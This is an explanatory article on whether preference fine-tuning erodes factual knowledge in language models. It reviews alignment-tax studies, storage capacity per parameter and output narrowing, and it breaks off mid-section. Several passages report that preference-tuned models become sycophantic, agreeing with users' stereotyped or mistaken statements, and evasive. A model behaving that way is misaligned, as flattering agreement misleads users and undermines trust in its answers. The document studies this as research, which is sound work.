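# Does preference fine-tuning take representational capacity away from factual knowledge?

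## The claim and what would have to be true

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn these models into assistants by training them further, first on example answers and then on judgements of which answer is better. The second step is called preference fine-tuning. Raters find the tuned models more helpful, but researchers have also seen scores on some tests fall afterwards, and tuned models still state wrong facts fluently. One explanation is that a network has a fixed capacity, that facts from early training take up much of it, and that preference fine-tuning reuses some of that capacity to produce answers that raters prefer.

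### From raw text to an assistant

Developers first pre-train a network on a very large body of text. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that define it, to make the actual next token more probable. The network picks up facts as a by-product, because it predicts sentences about 2006 better if something in its weights links that year to the right president. Pre-training produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", both Llama 3.1 405B Base and Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, named George W. Bush. The base model then ran on through the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar details of the year 2009, while Tülu 3 gave Bush's dates in office and stopped.

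Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe that later work followed. They hired about 40 contractors, had them write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but the text is now limited to prompts and good answers.

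Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between answers instead of examples to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Ouyang and colleagues ran it, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to score answers. The language model then answered new prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, limited the changes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, adjusting the weights so that the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

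The claim about lost facts concerns the preference stage, not the reinforcement learning that many developers now add on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The worry is understandable because the labelers in the GPT-3 work agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, and a labeler who cannot check a date will tend to reward an answer that looks right. The preference stage also doesn't reward facts that no training prompt covers.

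### Features, directions and probes

Asking whether a model still holds a fact requires some idea of what holding a fact means. Each layer of the network turns every token of text into a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. They usually model a feature, meaning a concept or pattern that the network represents, as a direction in that space.

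Sentiment is a clear case. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ran short invented film reviews through GPT-2, using adjectives like "incredible" in some and "horrible" in others. They recorded the activations at the adjective and subtracted the average for the negative reviews from the average for the positive ones, which gave them a direction. Projecting a token's activations onto this direction gives one number, high for positive words and low for negative ones.

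A probe gets at the same information by training. It is a simple classifier that takes activations as input, and a linear probe for sentiment learns a set of weights *w* such that

p(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w* · *a*)),

where *a* is the list of activations. In the first layer of GPT-2 the probe's direction and the one from subtraction nearly coincided, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical. A random direction scored about 0.005.

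However, the model may hardly use information that a probe can read. Tigges and colleagues tested this by replacing the value along a given direction in the model's activations with the value from a review of the opposite sentiment, then checking whether the output flipped. In Pythia-1.4b, on real film reviews, swapping along the probe's direction flipped 16.8 percent of the outputs, while swapping along a direction optimized for the purpose flipped 53.5 percent. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, a survey of methods for looking inside models, Naseem (2026) warns more generally that high probe accuracy does not establish that later computation uses the information.

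A fact is a link between two things, such as the name of a town and a year. Naseem reports that researchers have traced such links mainly to the multi-layer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that seem to work like a lookup table. "Capacity" can mean two things here. Storage capacity is the amount of information the weights can hold, in bits per parameter. Allocated capacity is the fraction of a dimension that a layer gives to one feature. It can be a fraction because features can overlap, which researchers call superposition. In principle, preference fine-tuning could take either kind of capacity away from facts.

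### Five conditions

The claim is that preference fine-tuning takes representational capacity away from factual knowledge. It needs all of the following.

1. Capacity is limited. A network of a given size can hold only so many facts or features.
2. The limit binds. The model has to be full, or nearly so, when preference training starts; saving a new file to a half-empty disk deletes nothing. A network with room to spare can still lose a fact by accident, if an update meant for something else disturbs the weights that held it, but then nothing has competed for the space.
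3. Preference training needs a meaningful share of the capacity. If courtesy, hedging and bulleted lists take few bits, or if the base model had already learned them from the web, there is little to make room for. The superficial alignment hypothesis, on which tuning teaches mostly format and style, implies a small demand.
4. That share comes from factual features. Training might as well take it from the calendar boilerplate that Llama produced after naming Bush, and nobody would notice.
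5. The observed errors reflect lost storage. The model has to give the wrong answer because the fact has gone, and not because something went wrong on the way from the fact to the answer.

There is little doubt that a finite network has finite capacity, but none of the other four conditions follows from that. They may also hold for some models and not for others, since a small network trained on a great deal of text is more likely to have used all its capacity than a large one trained on the same text.

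### One wrong date, three explanations

Suppose a fictitious town called Tarnholt was founded in 1843, and the pre-training text mentions it a few dozen times. The base model completes "Tarnholt was founded in" with 1843. Developers then fine-tune the model on preferences. When a user asks when Tarnholt was founded, the tuned model answers 1871 and adds a pleasant sentence about the railway.

The claim depends on reallocation being the explanation. If it is, preference training needed capacity for something else, perhaps a feature that tracks whether the user sounds worried, and reused the weights that linked Tarnholt to 1843, a rarely used date. Without that link, the model falls back on what is typical of similar towns, and 1871 is a reasonable guess. Rewording the question would not recover 1843, no probe would find it in any layer, and a developer would have to train the model on it again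 to restore it.

In a readout failure, the link between the town and its date survives. A probe can still recover 1843 from the middle layers' activations at the town's name. But tuning has changed the later layers that used to carry the date from the name to the position where the answer begins, and they now carry something else. Restoring the base model's weights in those layers alone brings back the right date.

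Under output reweighting, 1843 is still represented up to the last layer, but another answer gets a higher probability there. Suppose the base model gave 1843 a probability of 60 percent and 1871 a probability of 20 percent. Labelers who could not check the date liked answers with a story about the railway, and 1871 suits the story better, so tuning changed the probabilities to 30 and 50 percent. The assistant now answers 1871 most often, but still gives 1843 about six times in twenty. The same explanation covers an assistant that says it is not sure because hedged answers scored well in training.

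The user sees the same wrong date in every case, so a fall in test accuracy doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. Telling them apart takes repeated sampling, probes, or experiments on the weights. Even then, the explanations overlap a little. Tuning might weaken the link to 1843 without erasing it, so that a probe can still barely recover the date but the later layers no longer can. Different facts in one model may also go wrong in different ways. And the tuned model may miss some dates that the base model only guessed correctly by luck, in which case no knowledge was lost.

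### Two surveys and their evidence

Two surveys from February 2026 could leave a newcomer with opposite impressions of how preference fine-tuning affects factual knowledge. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, write that RLHF and similar training introduce an "Alignment Tax on tail knowledge". An alignment tax is a loss of capability that comes with training toward human preferences or safety, and tail knowledge is knowledge that appears rarely in the training text. Naseem writes that RLHF mostly affects the components that govern how a response begins and its style, while the circuits for core knowledge and reasoning, meaning the parts of the network that carry out those functions, "remain largely unchanged".

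The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The model that Badhe and colleagues describe hedges or abstains on obscure questions because wrong answers are penalized, or settles into a generic style that omits rare details. This is output reweighting, which could happen even if the network's knowledge circuits had not changed. Badhe and colleagues do discuss limited capacity and superposition, but as conditions that exist before tuning, when frequent patterns occupy the best of the space and rare facts end up in crowded, overlapping directions. Combining that passage with the one about the tax would suggest reallocation, but Badhe and colleagues do not make the connection, apart from using the word "compression" for the tuning stage. Naseem's statement, if it is right, counts directly against the fourth condition.

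Both statements go further than the studies cited for them. Badhe and colleagues cite seven works in their passage on the tax. Four concern open problems of RLHF, preference collapse, output diversity, and instruction tuning with GPT-4. The other three report benchmark scores for models before and after RLHF, so they are the natural place to look for evidence of a tax.

Badhe and colleagues cite Ouyang and colleagues to support the claim that reward models learn from a small dataset that leans heavily toward common knowledge. The dataset was small, at 33,000 prompts. Open-ended writing made up 45.6 percent of them and open questions 12.4 percent, but this breakdown by task does not show how common or rare the facts in them were. Ouyang and colleagues did find an alignment tax on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a passage, and on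 translation from French. SQuAD and DROP supply the passage that contains the answer, so a lower score on them is weak evidence that the model lost facts held in its weights.

The hedging and generic style are attributed to Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They warn that too much stress on avoiding harm produces "safe" answers that fail to help, but their concern is with harmful requests, not obscure ones. Their benchmark results are more relevant. RLHF lowered the scores of small models and generally raised those of the largest. The one test on which the largest models did not beat their base versions was TriviaQA, which is also the closest of their tests to plain recall. This is a hint that factual recall behaves differently from other abilities, but an overall trivia score does not separate rare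 facts from common ones, or facts the model has lost from facts it fails to state.

Badhe and colleagues also state that heavy instruction tuning can harm calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right) on rare facts. One of the two papers they cite there is *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023). When Lin and colleagues tuned a three-billion-parameter model, its reading comprehension and translation declined as its reward rose, a clear alignment tax. They measured the decline by accuracy, word overlap with the correct answer, and a standard translation score. None of these measures calibration, and none of the benchmarks groups facts by rarity.

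Naseem's evidence is weaker. He attributes the finding about unchanged circuits to "circuit analysis of pre- and post-RLHF models" but cites only one study, by Tigges and colleagues, on sentiment. That study used GPT-2 and Pythia, base models that had not been through RLHF, and its main text contains no comparison of a model before and after tuning. Naseem repeats the finding in a summary table without naming a study. He may still be right, but the support would have to come from work that compares the same model before and after preference training.

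## What models lose when they are tuned on preferences

Several researchers have compared the same model's answers and scores before and after preference training, without examining its circuits. Some scores fell a long way and others hardly moved. The largest drops were mostly on tests that require little factual recall.

### The trade between reward and test scores

Lin and colleagues found the drop in reading comprehension and translation in OpenLLaMA-3B, which they trained mainly by rejection sampling. In each round, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the model trains on the selected answers. They compared each tuned model with the checkpoint just before this stage, which had already been through SFT, so their figures measure the loss from preference training alone.

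Accuracy on commonsense questions, by contrast, rose slightly at first and then fell. It stayed between roughly 54 and 55 percent across the methods and settings that Lin and colleagues plotted, while translation from French ranged from about 5 to about 30 on BLEU, a score that counts word overlap with a reference translation. The commonsense set includes ARC, a collection of school science questions without accompanying passages, so it is the closest the study comes to a test of stored knowledge. A model also loses most of its BLEU score if it adds a friendly comment to its translation or replies to the French sentence instead of translating it, so the steep fall in translation scores probably does not mean that the model forgot French.

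The remedy that worked best was also one of the simplest. Lin and colleagues took the weights before preference training, θ₀, and the weights after it, θ, and mixed them:

θ_mix = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, with α between 0 and 1.

At a given reward, the mixed model kept more of its test scores than nearly every alternative tested, including early stopping and penalties on weight changes. It also beat replaying pre-training text on two of three benchmarks, even when there was four times as much replayed text as preference data. On Zephyr-7B-β, a version of Mistral 7B tuned with DPO, letting the mixing ratio differ between the lower, middle and upper layers raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. GPT-4, used as a judge, also preferred the model's chat answers to a reference model's more often, 9.3 percent of the time compared with 8.1 percent before.

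This recovery does not by itself count against overwriting, because θ₀ still contains whatever θ lost, and mixing puts part of it back. But if old and new content had competed for the same weights, restoring the old should have removed some of the new. Lin and colleagues did see that kind of loss overall. When they mixed only the lowest eight of the 26 layers, however, reward and reading comprehension both improved. Something in the tuned lower layers was hurting both, which is hard to explain as competition for space.

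Averaging can also work in a network with spare capacity. Suppose θ₀ is near a minimum of the translation loss. A small step away from θ₀ then increases that loss by an amount that grows with the square of the step, while the reward grows roughly in proportion to the step. Averaging that keeps 80 percent of the step keeps 80 percent of the gain in reward but only 64 percent of the increase in loss. This is a rough approximation, and real training steps may be too large for it, but it doesn't depend on how much of the network's capacity is in use.

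Lin and colleagues explain the recovery with a simplified mathematical model in which two networks each rely on *n* features, any of which may fail. If the networks' tasks are alike and they share no features, the averaged network is as reliable as a single one with 2*n* features, but averaging gains nothing if they share all *n*. The researchers argue that tasks are most alike in the lower layers, where better word representations help with everything. On this account, preference training may well have replaced some features with others, but the explanation does not involve a shortage of capacity.

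### Truthfulness falls mostly at the imitation stage

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured something closer to facts. They tested four base models, Llama-7B and three sizes of Pythia from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, before tuning, after SFT and after preference training. The training data were dialogues that Anthropic had collected to train for helpfulness and harmlessness, with about 100,000 prompts that each had a chosen and a rejected answer. The models learned to imitate the chosen answers during SFT. Li and colleagues then ran DPO and PPO separately from the SFT checkpoint. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF.

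The truthfulness test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For each question, the model received four or five possible answers and had to repeat the correct one. Accuracy fell in every model, by an average of 25 percent across the models and both algorithms.

The 25 percent fall in truthfulness is almost certainly a relative change. Li and colleagues also report a 31 percent improvement on a test of ethical judgement, where the average rate of missed wrongdoing fell from 56.8 percent to 38.3 percent after PPO and 40.3 percent after DPO. Those drops average about 31 percent of the starting rate, but each is less than 19 percentage points. Calculated the same way, a 25 percent fall in truthfulness would take a model from 40 percent correct to 30 percent, not 15 percent. Li and colleagues describe the decrease as slight in their figure caption.

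SFT caused most of the fall. This weakens the claim about preference training, because a model in SFT only imitates answers and never compares them. Preferences could still have shaped the training if the imitated answers were the preferred ones, but the reward and the comparison between answers did not cause most of the loss.

TruthfulQA in this form is also a weak test of recall, because the correct answer is already in the prompt and the model has to choose it over a familiar falsehood. Changes in behaviour, rather than lost knowledge, could lower the score. In the same study, the models went from agreeing with under 40 percent of stereotyped statements to agreeing with over 80 percent, and most of the rise again came at SFT. Li and colleagues suggest that training on helpful dialogues makes models sycophantic, meaning inclined to agree with the user. Such models may also accept popular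 misconceptions more easily.

One of the training examples singled out as likely to harm truthfulness asks for the best-selling candy in the United States, and neither of its two answers names a candy. A model that imitates such answers learns to be evasive, without necessarily forgetting anything about candy.

Li and colleagues expect similar trends in models above seven billion parameters, but the gains Bai and colleagues saw in their largest models are a reason to doubt this.

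### Three tasks, three different losses

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) examines where a single DPO recipe damaged a model. Yuan tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 647 preference pairs about company filings. In 447 pairs, the chosen answer was a long analysis, and the rejected answer was a shorter version without its numbers, dates and section references. In the other 200, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool.

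Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and tested three skills. In the extraction task, the model reads a passage and returns a company's stock symbol, a section and a filing date. In the JSON task, it writes a structured call to a software tool. In the router task, it sorts a query into one of five categories by printing a label such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE. Yuan had decided in advance to count a task as unchanged only if the confidence intervals for the change lay entirely within five points of zero. Extraction met this standard, JSON narrowly missed it, and the router task missed it by a wide margin.

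| Task | Correct before DPO (%) | Correct after DPO (%) | Change (points) | Change in log-probability of the correct answer (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| JSON | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −1.04 |
| Router | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −1.47 |

To follow the training itself, Yuan tracked the preference margin, which is how far DPO has separated the chosen answer from the rejected one. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* of |*y*| tokens, let

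r(x, y) = (1/|y|) · [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the model before DPO. The margin is then

m = β · [r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)], with β = 0.5.

The margin grew to about 7, and at least 96 percent of it came from making rejected answers less probable. At β = 0.5, a margin of 7 is a gap of 14 nats per token, so the rejected text became about a million times less probable per token. The margin was only about 3 on the model without the numerical compression that Yuan used in training. The probability of the chosen answers held nearly steady, partly because Yuan had added an SFT term to the loss. Making some answers improbable does not obviously require much capacity. But Yuan notes that the source of the margin may not be the source of the damage, and did not run the version without the SFT term, which could separate the two.

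The router made two kinds of errors. Midway through training, nearly 20 percent of its outputs were invented labels, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, which look right but are not among the five valid labels. That share fell to 11 percent by the end, while the share of valid but wrong labels kept rising, from 15 percent early in training to 26 percent. Yuan notes that the router's short labels are the format least like the long prose in most preference pairs, though three tasks are too few to show that this caused the errors.

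Yuan trained the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions to them. These additions amounted to 0.034 percent of the parameters and sat only in attention layers, which move information between tokens. The multi-layer perceptrons, where researchers have mostly located factual links, did not change. So a model can lose 30 points on a task without any change to the weights most likely to hold its facts.

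DPO may still have overwritten something on a small scale. The SFT before it had taught the model router labels and JSON calls through the same small additions that DPO then continued to train. Neither stage had examples of the extraction format, and extraction still worked after DPO. If DPO did overwrite something, it was probably a recently learned convention about labels. But the pattern has other possible explanations, including the overlap between the companies in the extraction test and those in the preference pairs.

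### When every sample gives the same answer

Preference training can also narrow the range of answers a model gives, even when its accuracy doesn't fall. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, a tuned model, 790 TruthfulQA questions ten times each and grouped answers that shared enough of their wording. For 40 percent of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. For example, when asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the model answered every time, in slightly different words, that the seeds pass through harmlessly. It gave more than one answer when asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, for which there is both a popular misquotation and a historical version.

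On a subset of 200 questions, the tuned model's answers to a question all fell into a single group 28.5 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the base model.

This matters for estimates of uncertainty. A common method samples several answers and treats disagreement among them as a sign of doubt. If all ten agree, the method reports no doubt whether the answer is right or wrong. Liu measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. On the questions with one group, sampling scored exactly 0.5, which is chance. Token entropy did a little better, at 0.603. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens *v*:

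H = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

A score of 0.603 is weak, but it means the probabilities still hold some information about likely errors after the answers have stopped varying.

The narrowing also makes it harder to check whether a fact has been lost. In the Tarnholt example, the tuned assistant still gave the right year, 1843, about six times in twenty, so repeated sampling would have uncovered it. Stronger preference training could lower that share until all of a hundred samples returned 1871, even with 1843 still stored in the network. Getting the same wrong answer in every sample is therefore poor evidence that the fact has been erased.

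Liu measured how outputs narrow at successive stages of training, as did Li and colleagues. The last two rows show perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the model's own text is, so lower values mean narrower output.

| Models | Measure | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B to Zephyr | Questions with one group of answers (%) | 0.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | Liu |
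| Mistral 7B to Zephyr | Average groups among ten answers | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | Liu |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Tülu 3 | Questions with one group of answers (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 (after DPO and further reinforcement learning) | Liu |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Tülu 3 | Average groups among ten answers | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 (after DPO and further reinforcement learning) | Liu |
| Llama-7B | Perplexity | 6.38 | 6.10 | 5.94 (DPO), 5.72 (PPO) | Li and colleagues |
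| Pythia-6.9B | Perplexity | 6.55 | 6.08 | 6.02 (DPO), 5.92 (PPO) | Li and colleagues |

Liu concludes that DPO, not SFT, causes the collapse. The Zephyr figures support this only in part. The rise from 1.5 to 4 percent is a change from three questions to eight out of 200, and the average number of groups fell by about as much during SFT as during DPO. In Tülu 3, the later stages restored some of the variety that SFT had removed. Answer length also affected the result in a check on 50 questions with Qwen3-14B, where the share with a single group was 32 percent when Liu cut answers off at 40 tokens and 8 percent at 200 tokens. Every comparison shows some narrowing, but its size depends heavily on the training recipe and the measure.

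None of these columns measures factual knowledge. A more direct test would be to give a model closed-book questions, with no passage and no list of options, at every checkpoint of its training. Olmo 3, a family of open models, is well suited to this. *Olmo 3* (2025) treats SFT, preference tuning (DPO) and reinforcement learning as separate stages, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) draws on 13 checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter version. Six of them went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. If recall fell at the DPO checkpoints and held steady in those six, that would suggest preference training was the cause. A fall at SFT would match the pattern Li and colleagues found.

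Olmo 3 does become more sycophantic at the preference stage. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the seven-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubles after DPO and stays high through the later reinforcement learning. Half of the preference pairs that the study describes matched an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and a GPT model judged the other half. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the pairs of large-model and small-model answers alone. After preference training that increases sycophancy, a model would score lower on a factual test that included a user's mistaken suggestion in the question, even if it had kept every fact.

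### The argument for a negative tax

Some alignment researchers object to the word "tax" because they think preference tuning makes models more capable. They point out that tuned GPT-4 is both better behaved and far more useful than its base model. Test scores partly support their view, including those same gains and the early rise in OpenLLaMA-3B's commonsense accuracy. If preference tuning does improve capability, they argue, developers have a commercial reason to adopt it.

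Critics reply that usefulness and alignment are nearly the same measurement in this comparison. A base model that ignores instructions does badly on both, so tuning may only have made existing abilities easier to reach. They say that if tuning had removed an ability, the base model would occasionally, with the right prompt and some luck, do something that the tuned model never does. Another reply is that raters reward helpfulness and harmlessness together. Training for helpfulness alone might have improved the model more. If so, the harmlessness training still held the model back, but the overall gain hides this.

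Part of the disagreement is about definitions. "Alignment tax" can mean the capability a model loses in tuning, or the extra difficulty of building a safe system compared with an unsafe one. A model could gain capability from tuning even if making it safe is much harder. Only the first meaning is relevant to factual knowledge, and an average gain in capability doesn't refute the claim that tuning takes capacity away from facts, because a model could lose facts while improving at other tasks.

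If tuning makes abilities easier to reach, as the critics argue, a plain test understates what the base model knew. A tuned model could then have lost some facts and still score higher, because it follows the question format better. A fair comparison would give the base model worked examples and several attempts at each question.

### Why a lower score leaves the cause open

A lower score may not mean the model has lost anything. Midway through Yuan's training runs, accuracy on the extraction task averaged 61.6 percent when the scoring program required an exact match, but 98.8 percent when it treated "Item 1" and "1" as the same section, because the model had changed how it wrote the answer. Liu also scored one set of TruthfulQA answers in two ways. Based on word overlap with the reference answers, 25.9 percent were correct, compared with 54.6 percent when another language model judged them.

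Even if the scoring is sound and the model does give more wrong answers, accuracy records only whether the correct answer came first, so similar shifts in probability can change it a lot or hardly at all. In Yuan's JSON task, the per-token probability of the correct output fell to about 35 percent of its former value, but accuracy dropped by less than four points. In the router task, the probability fell to about 23 percent of its former value and accuracy dropped by 30 points. The correct JSON output usually had a large enough lead to stay first, which the correct router label often lacked.

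A fall in closed-book accuracy would not by itself show that facts had been erased, because accuracy also falls when later layers fail to extract a fact or when the model ranks another answer slightly higher. A steady score would not rule out reallocation either, since a fact can become much weaker and still be the model's top answer. Reallocation also requires that the model had little spare capacity before preference training began, and checking that requires measuring how much a network can store.

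## How much a network can store, and when two kinds of data compete

Researchers can measure how much a network stores by training it on invented facts, because they then know exactly how much information there was to learn.

### Counting facts in bits

A choice among *D* equally likely values carries log₂ *D* bits of information, so a university picked at random from a list of 300 carries about 8.2 bits. A model that gives the right university a probability *q* still lacks −log₂ *q* of those bits. It has therefore learned

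log₂ *D* + log₂ *q* bits.

If *q* is 1/300, the model has learned nothing. If *q* is 1/2, it has learned 7.2 of the 8.2 bits, although it would name the right university only half the time when sampled.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which came to about 47.6 bits with the choice of pronoun, leaving aside the name. For *N* people and a network with *P* parameters, they calculated storage as

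R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P,

where N₀ is the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes, p₁ the model's loss on a name and p₂ its summed loss on the attributes. Stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from" don't count, because they say nothing about the person.

When training presented each fact 1,000 times, in a new wording each time, GPT-2-style models of 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Their depth and width hardly affected this. With 100 presentations per fact, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. The models could also use most of this knowledge. After Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of the people in the training data, the models could answer questions about the other half.

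Removing the multi-layer perceptrons barely changed the figure at 1,000 exposures but reduced it by a factor of more than 1.5 at 100 exposures. Attention layers can evidently store facts too, so an update that changes only those layers, like Yuan's, could in principle overwrite some facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the trained weights to fewer digits. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 (int8) barely reduced storage, while rounding to 4 bits (int4) cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Since an 8-bit weight can hold at most 8 bits, the networks were using about a quarter of the theoretical limit. The int8 result also shows that a network can keep its facts after a small change to every weight, although a tuning update, unlike rounding, moves many weights in a coordinated direction. *Linger and Lose* (2026) examines low precision during training. It describes small models trained at precisions from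 16 bits down to three-valued weights, on 2.25 bits of biography per parameter, which is more than they can store. In runs that collapsed, measured storage moved back and forth between low and partial levels instead of settling at a limit.

### Why random strings give a higher figure

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They define memorization as compression. If a sequence *x* takes H(x) bits to write down, and H(x | θ) bits for someone who has the model θ and can use its predictions, then the model has memorized

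mem(x, θ) = H(x) − H(x | θ).

They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Such a sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits and has no pattern that would allow it to be compressed. As the datasets grew, total memorization rose and then levelled off. The plateau averaged 3.51 bits per parameter in 16-bit training, and doubling the precision to 32 bits raised it only to 3.83.

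Allen-Zhu and Li computed the lower, two-bit figure from the loss and used quantization (rounding the weights) as a further test, so Morris and colleagues are mistaken in attributing the figure to quantization. The gap more likely arises because the two studies count different things. Every token of a random string counts toward the 3.6 bits. A model trained on biographies also has to learn sentence patterns, the spelling of 300 universities and how to retrieve each fact from many wordings, none of which counts toward the 2 bits. Measured storage of facts fell only slightly when Llama 2 wrote the biographies and added irrelevant details, so uncounted text may not explain the whole gap, and neither study isolates the cause.

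The number of bits per parameter also varies within the same kind of test. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 for another family of small transformers on random data. That is the most the models stored in the runs tried, so it isn't an upper limit. Bits per parameter depends on the data and training as well as the network, and the two-bit figure is more relevant for facts in ordinary sentences.

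### What longer searches for the limit found

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies tuned their training too little. They trained one-layer transformers on random triples such as (Paris, capital_of, France), allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact, and searched for the smallest width *d* at which a model got all *N* facts right. The widths fitted

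d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09,

which means that the number of facts grows exponentially with width. At 49,920 facts, the attention and feed-forward layers needed only 4,617 parameters, or less than one parameter for every ten facts. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as in some earlier work, the parameters in these layers grew faster than the number of facts.

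This result is compatible with the two-bit figure because most of the storage had moved to the embedding table, which holds a list of *d* numbers for every token. Each entity had its own token, and the table accounted for 99 percent of the parameters in the largest models. Counting all parameters, the six largest datasets gave 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, and the figure seemed to be levelling off. In another experiment, the number of facts stayed at 9,216 while the number of entities fell from 9,216 to 96 and the number of relations rose from 1 to 96. With the smaller table, the width *d* had to rise from 6 to 45. The model stored about 2.2 bits per parameter overall with 9,216 entities and about 1.8 with 96.

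More careful training therefore changed the allocation of bits much more than their total number. The study covers fewer than 50,000 facts and very narrow models, and it does not test whether the logarithmic law holds when the vocabulary stays fixed, as it does during fine-tuning. Theory also allows denser storage. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that √N parameters are enough to memorize *N* facts, up to logarithmic factors. Training achieved two bits per parameter in these experiments, but nobody has shown that this is a law. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applies a similar count to LoRA additions like those Yuan trained.

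### Whether real models are full

A real model is trained on far more text than it could store. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes.

The model may still store facts at less than the maximum rate. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a 7-billion-parameter model could hold at 2 bits per parameter. But reaching the maximum rate takes around 1,000 exposures to each fact, and web text mentions most obscure facts far less often. The imaginary town of Tarnholt has only a few dozen mentions, fewer than even the 100 exposures that gave 1 bit per parameter. So a network that is too small for its training text can still have room to store more of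 the facts in it, if it is trained on them more.

Slow learning can easily be mistaken for a lack of space, as an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li shows. Seven-eighths of their training tokens were "junk" biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million people, so large that the model saw each person less than once on average. When the model saw each useful biography 100 times, it stored 20 times less about them than it did without junk. The junk could hardly have filled the network, because the model learned almost nothing about the people in it. After 1,000 exposures, storage of the useful biographies was only 1.3 times lower than in the 100-exposure run without junk. Starting every useful biography with a special token adds no capacity, yet it shrank the drop at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, so the junk had mostly been slowing the learning of useful facts.

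Larger released models recall more facts, but this does not show that the models have reached their storage limit. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) put about 1,300 questions of varying obscurity to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91 percent of the variation in accuracy. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total count predicted recall better than the active count did. Scores on reasoning benchmarks have improved quickly for models of a given size, but Li found no clear gain in factual recall per parameter over time.

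The lack of progress is some evidence that models have little unused capacity, since better training might otherwise have filled some of it. But bigger models also learn a fact from fewer exposures, so recall would rise with size even if none of the models were full. The scores also measure only what a model answers, and Li notes that a policy of refusing can lower them by tens of percentage points even when the model could otherwise state the facts.

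### The knapsack argument

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that two kinds of data can compete for storage. It compares a network to someone packing a knapsack, who fills a limited space with whatever is worth most per unit of room. The worth of a stored bit is how much it lowers the average loss on the training mixture.

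Suppose the training data consist only of random facts, each of which comes up with frequency *p*, and together they contain *H* bits. The lowest loss that a network with a capacity of *M* bits can reach is

F₁(M) = C₁ + p · max(H − M, 0).

Each additional bit lowers the loss by *p* until the network has stored every fact. Web text behaves differently, because common patterns help a great deal and later ones help less and less. Its loss roughly follows a power law,

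F₂(M) = C₂ + A · M^(−α),

so one more bit lowers it by αA · M^(−α−1), an amount that shrinks as *M* grows.

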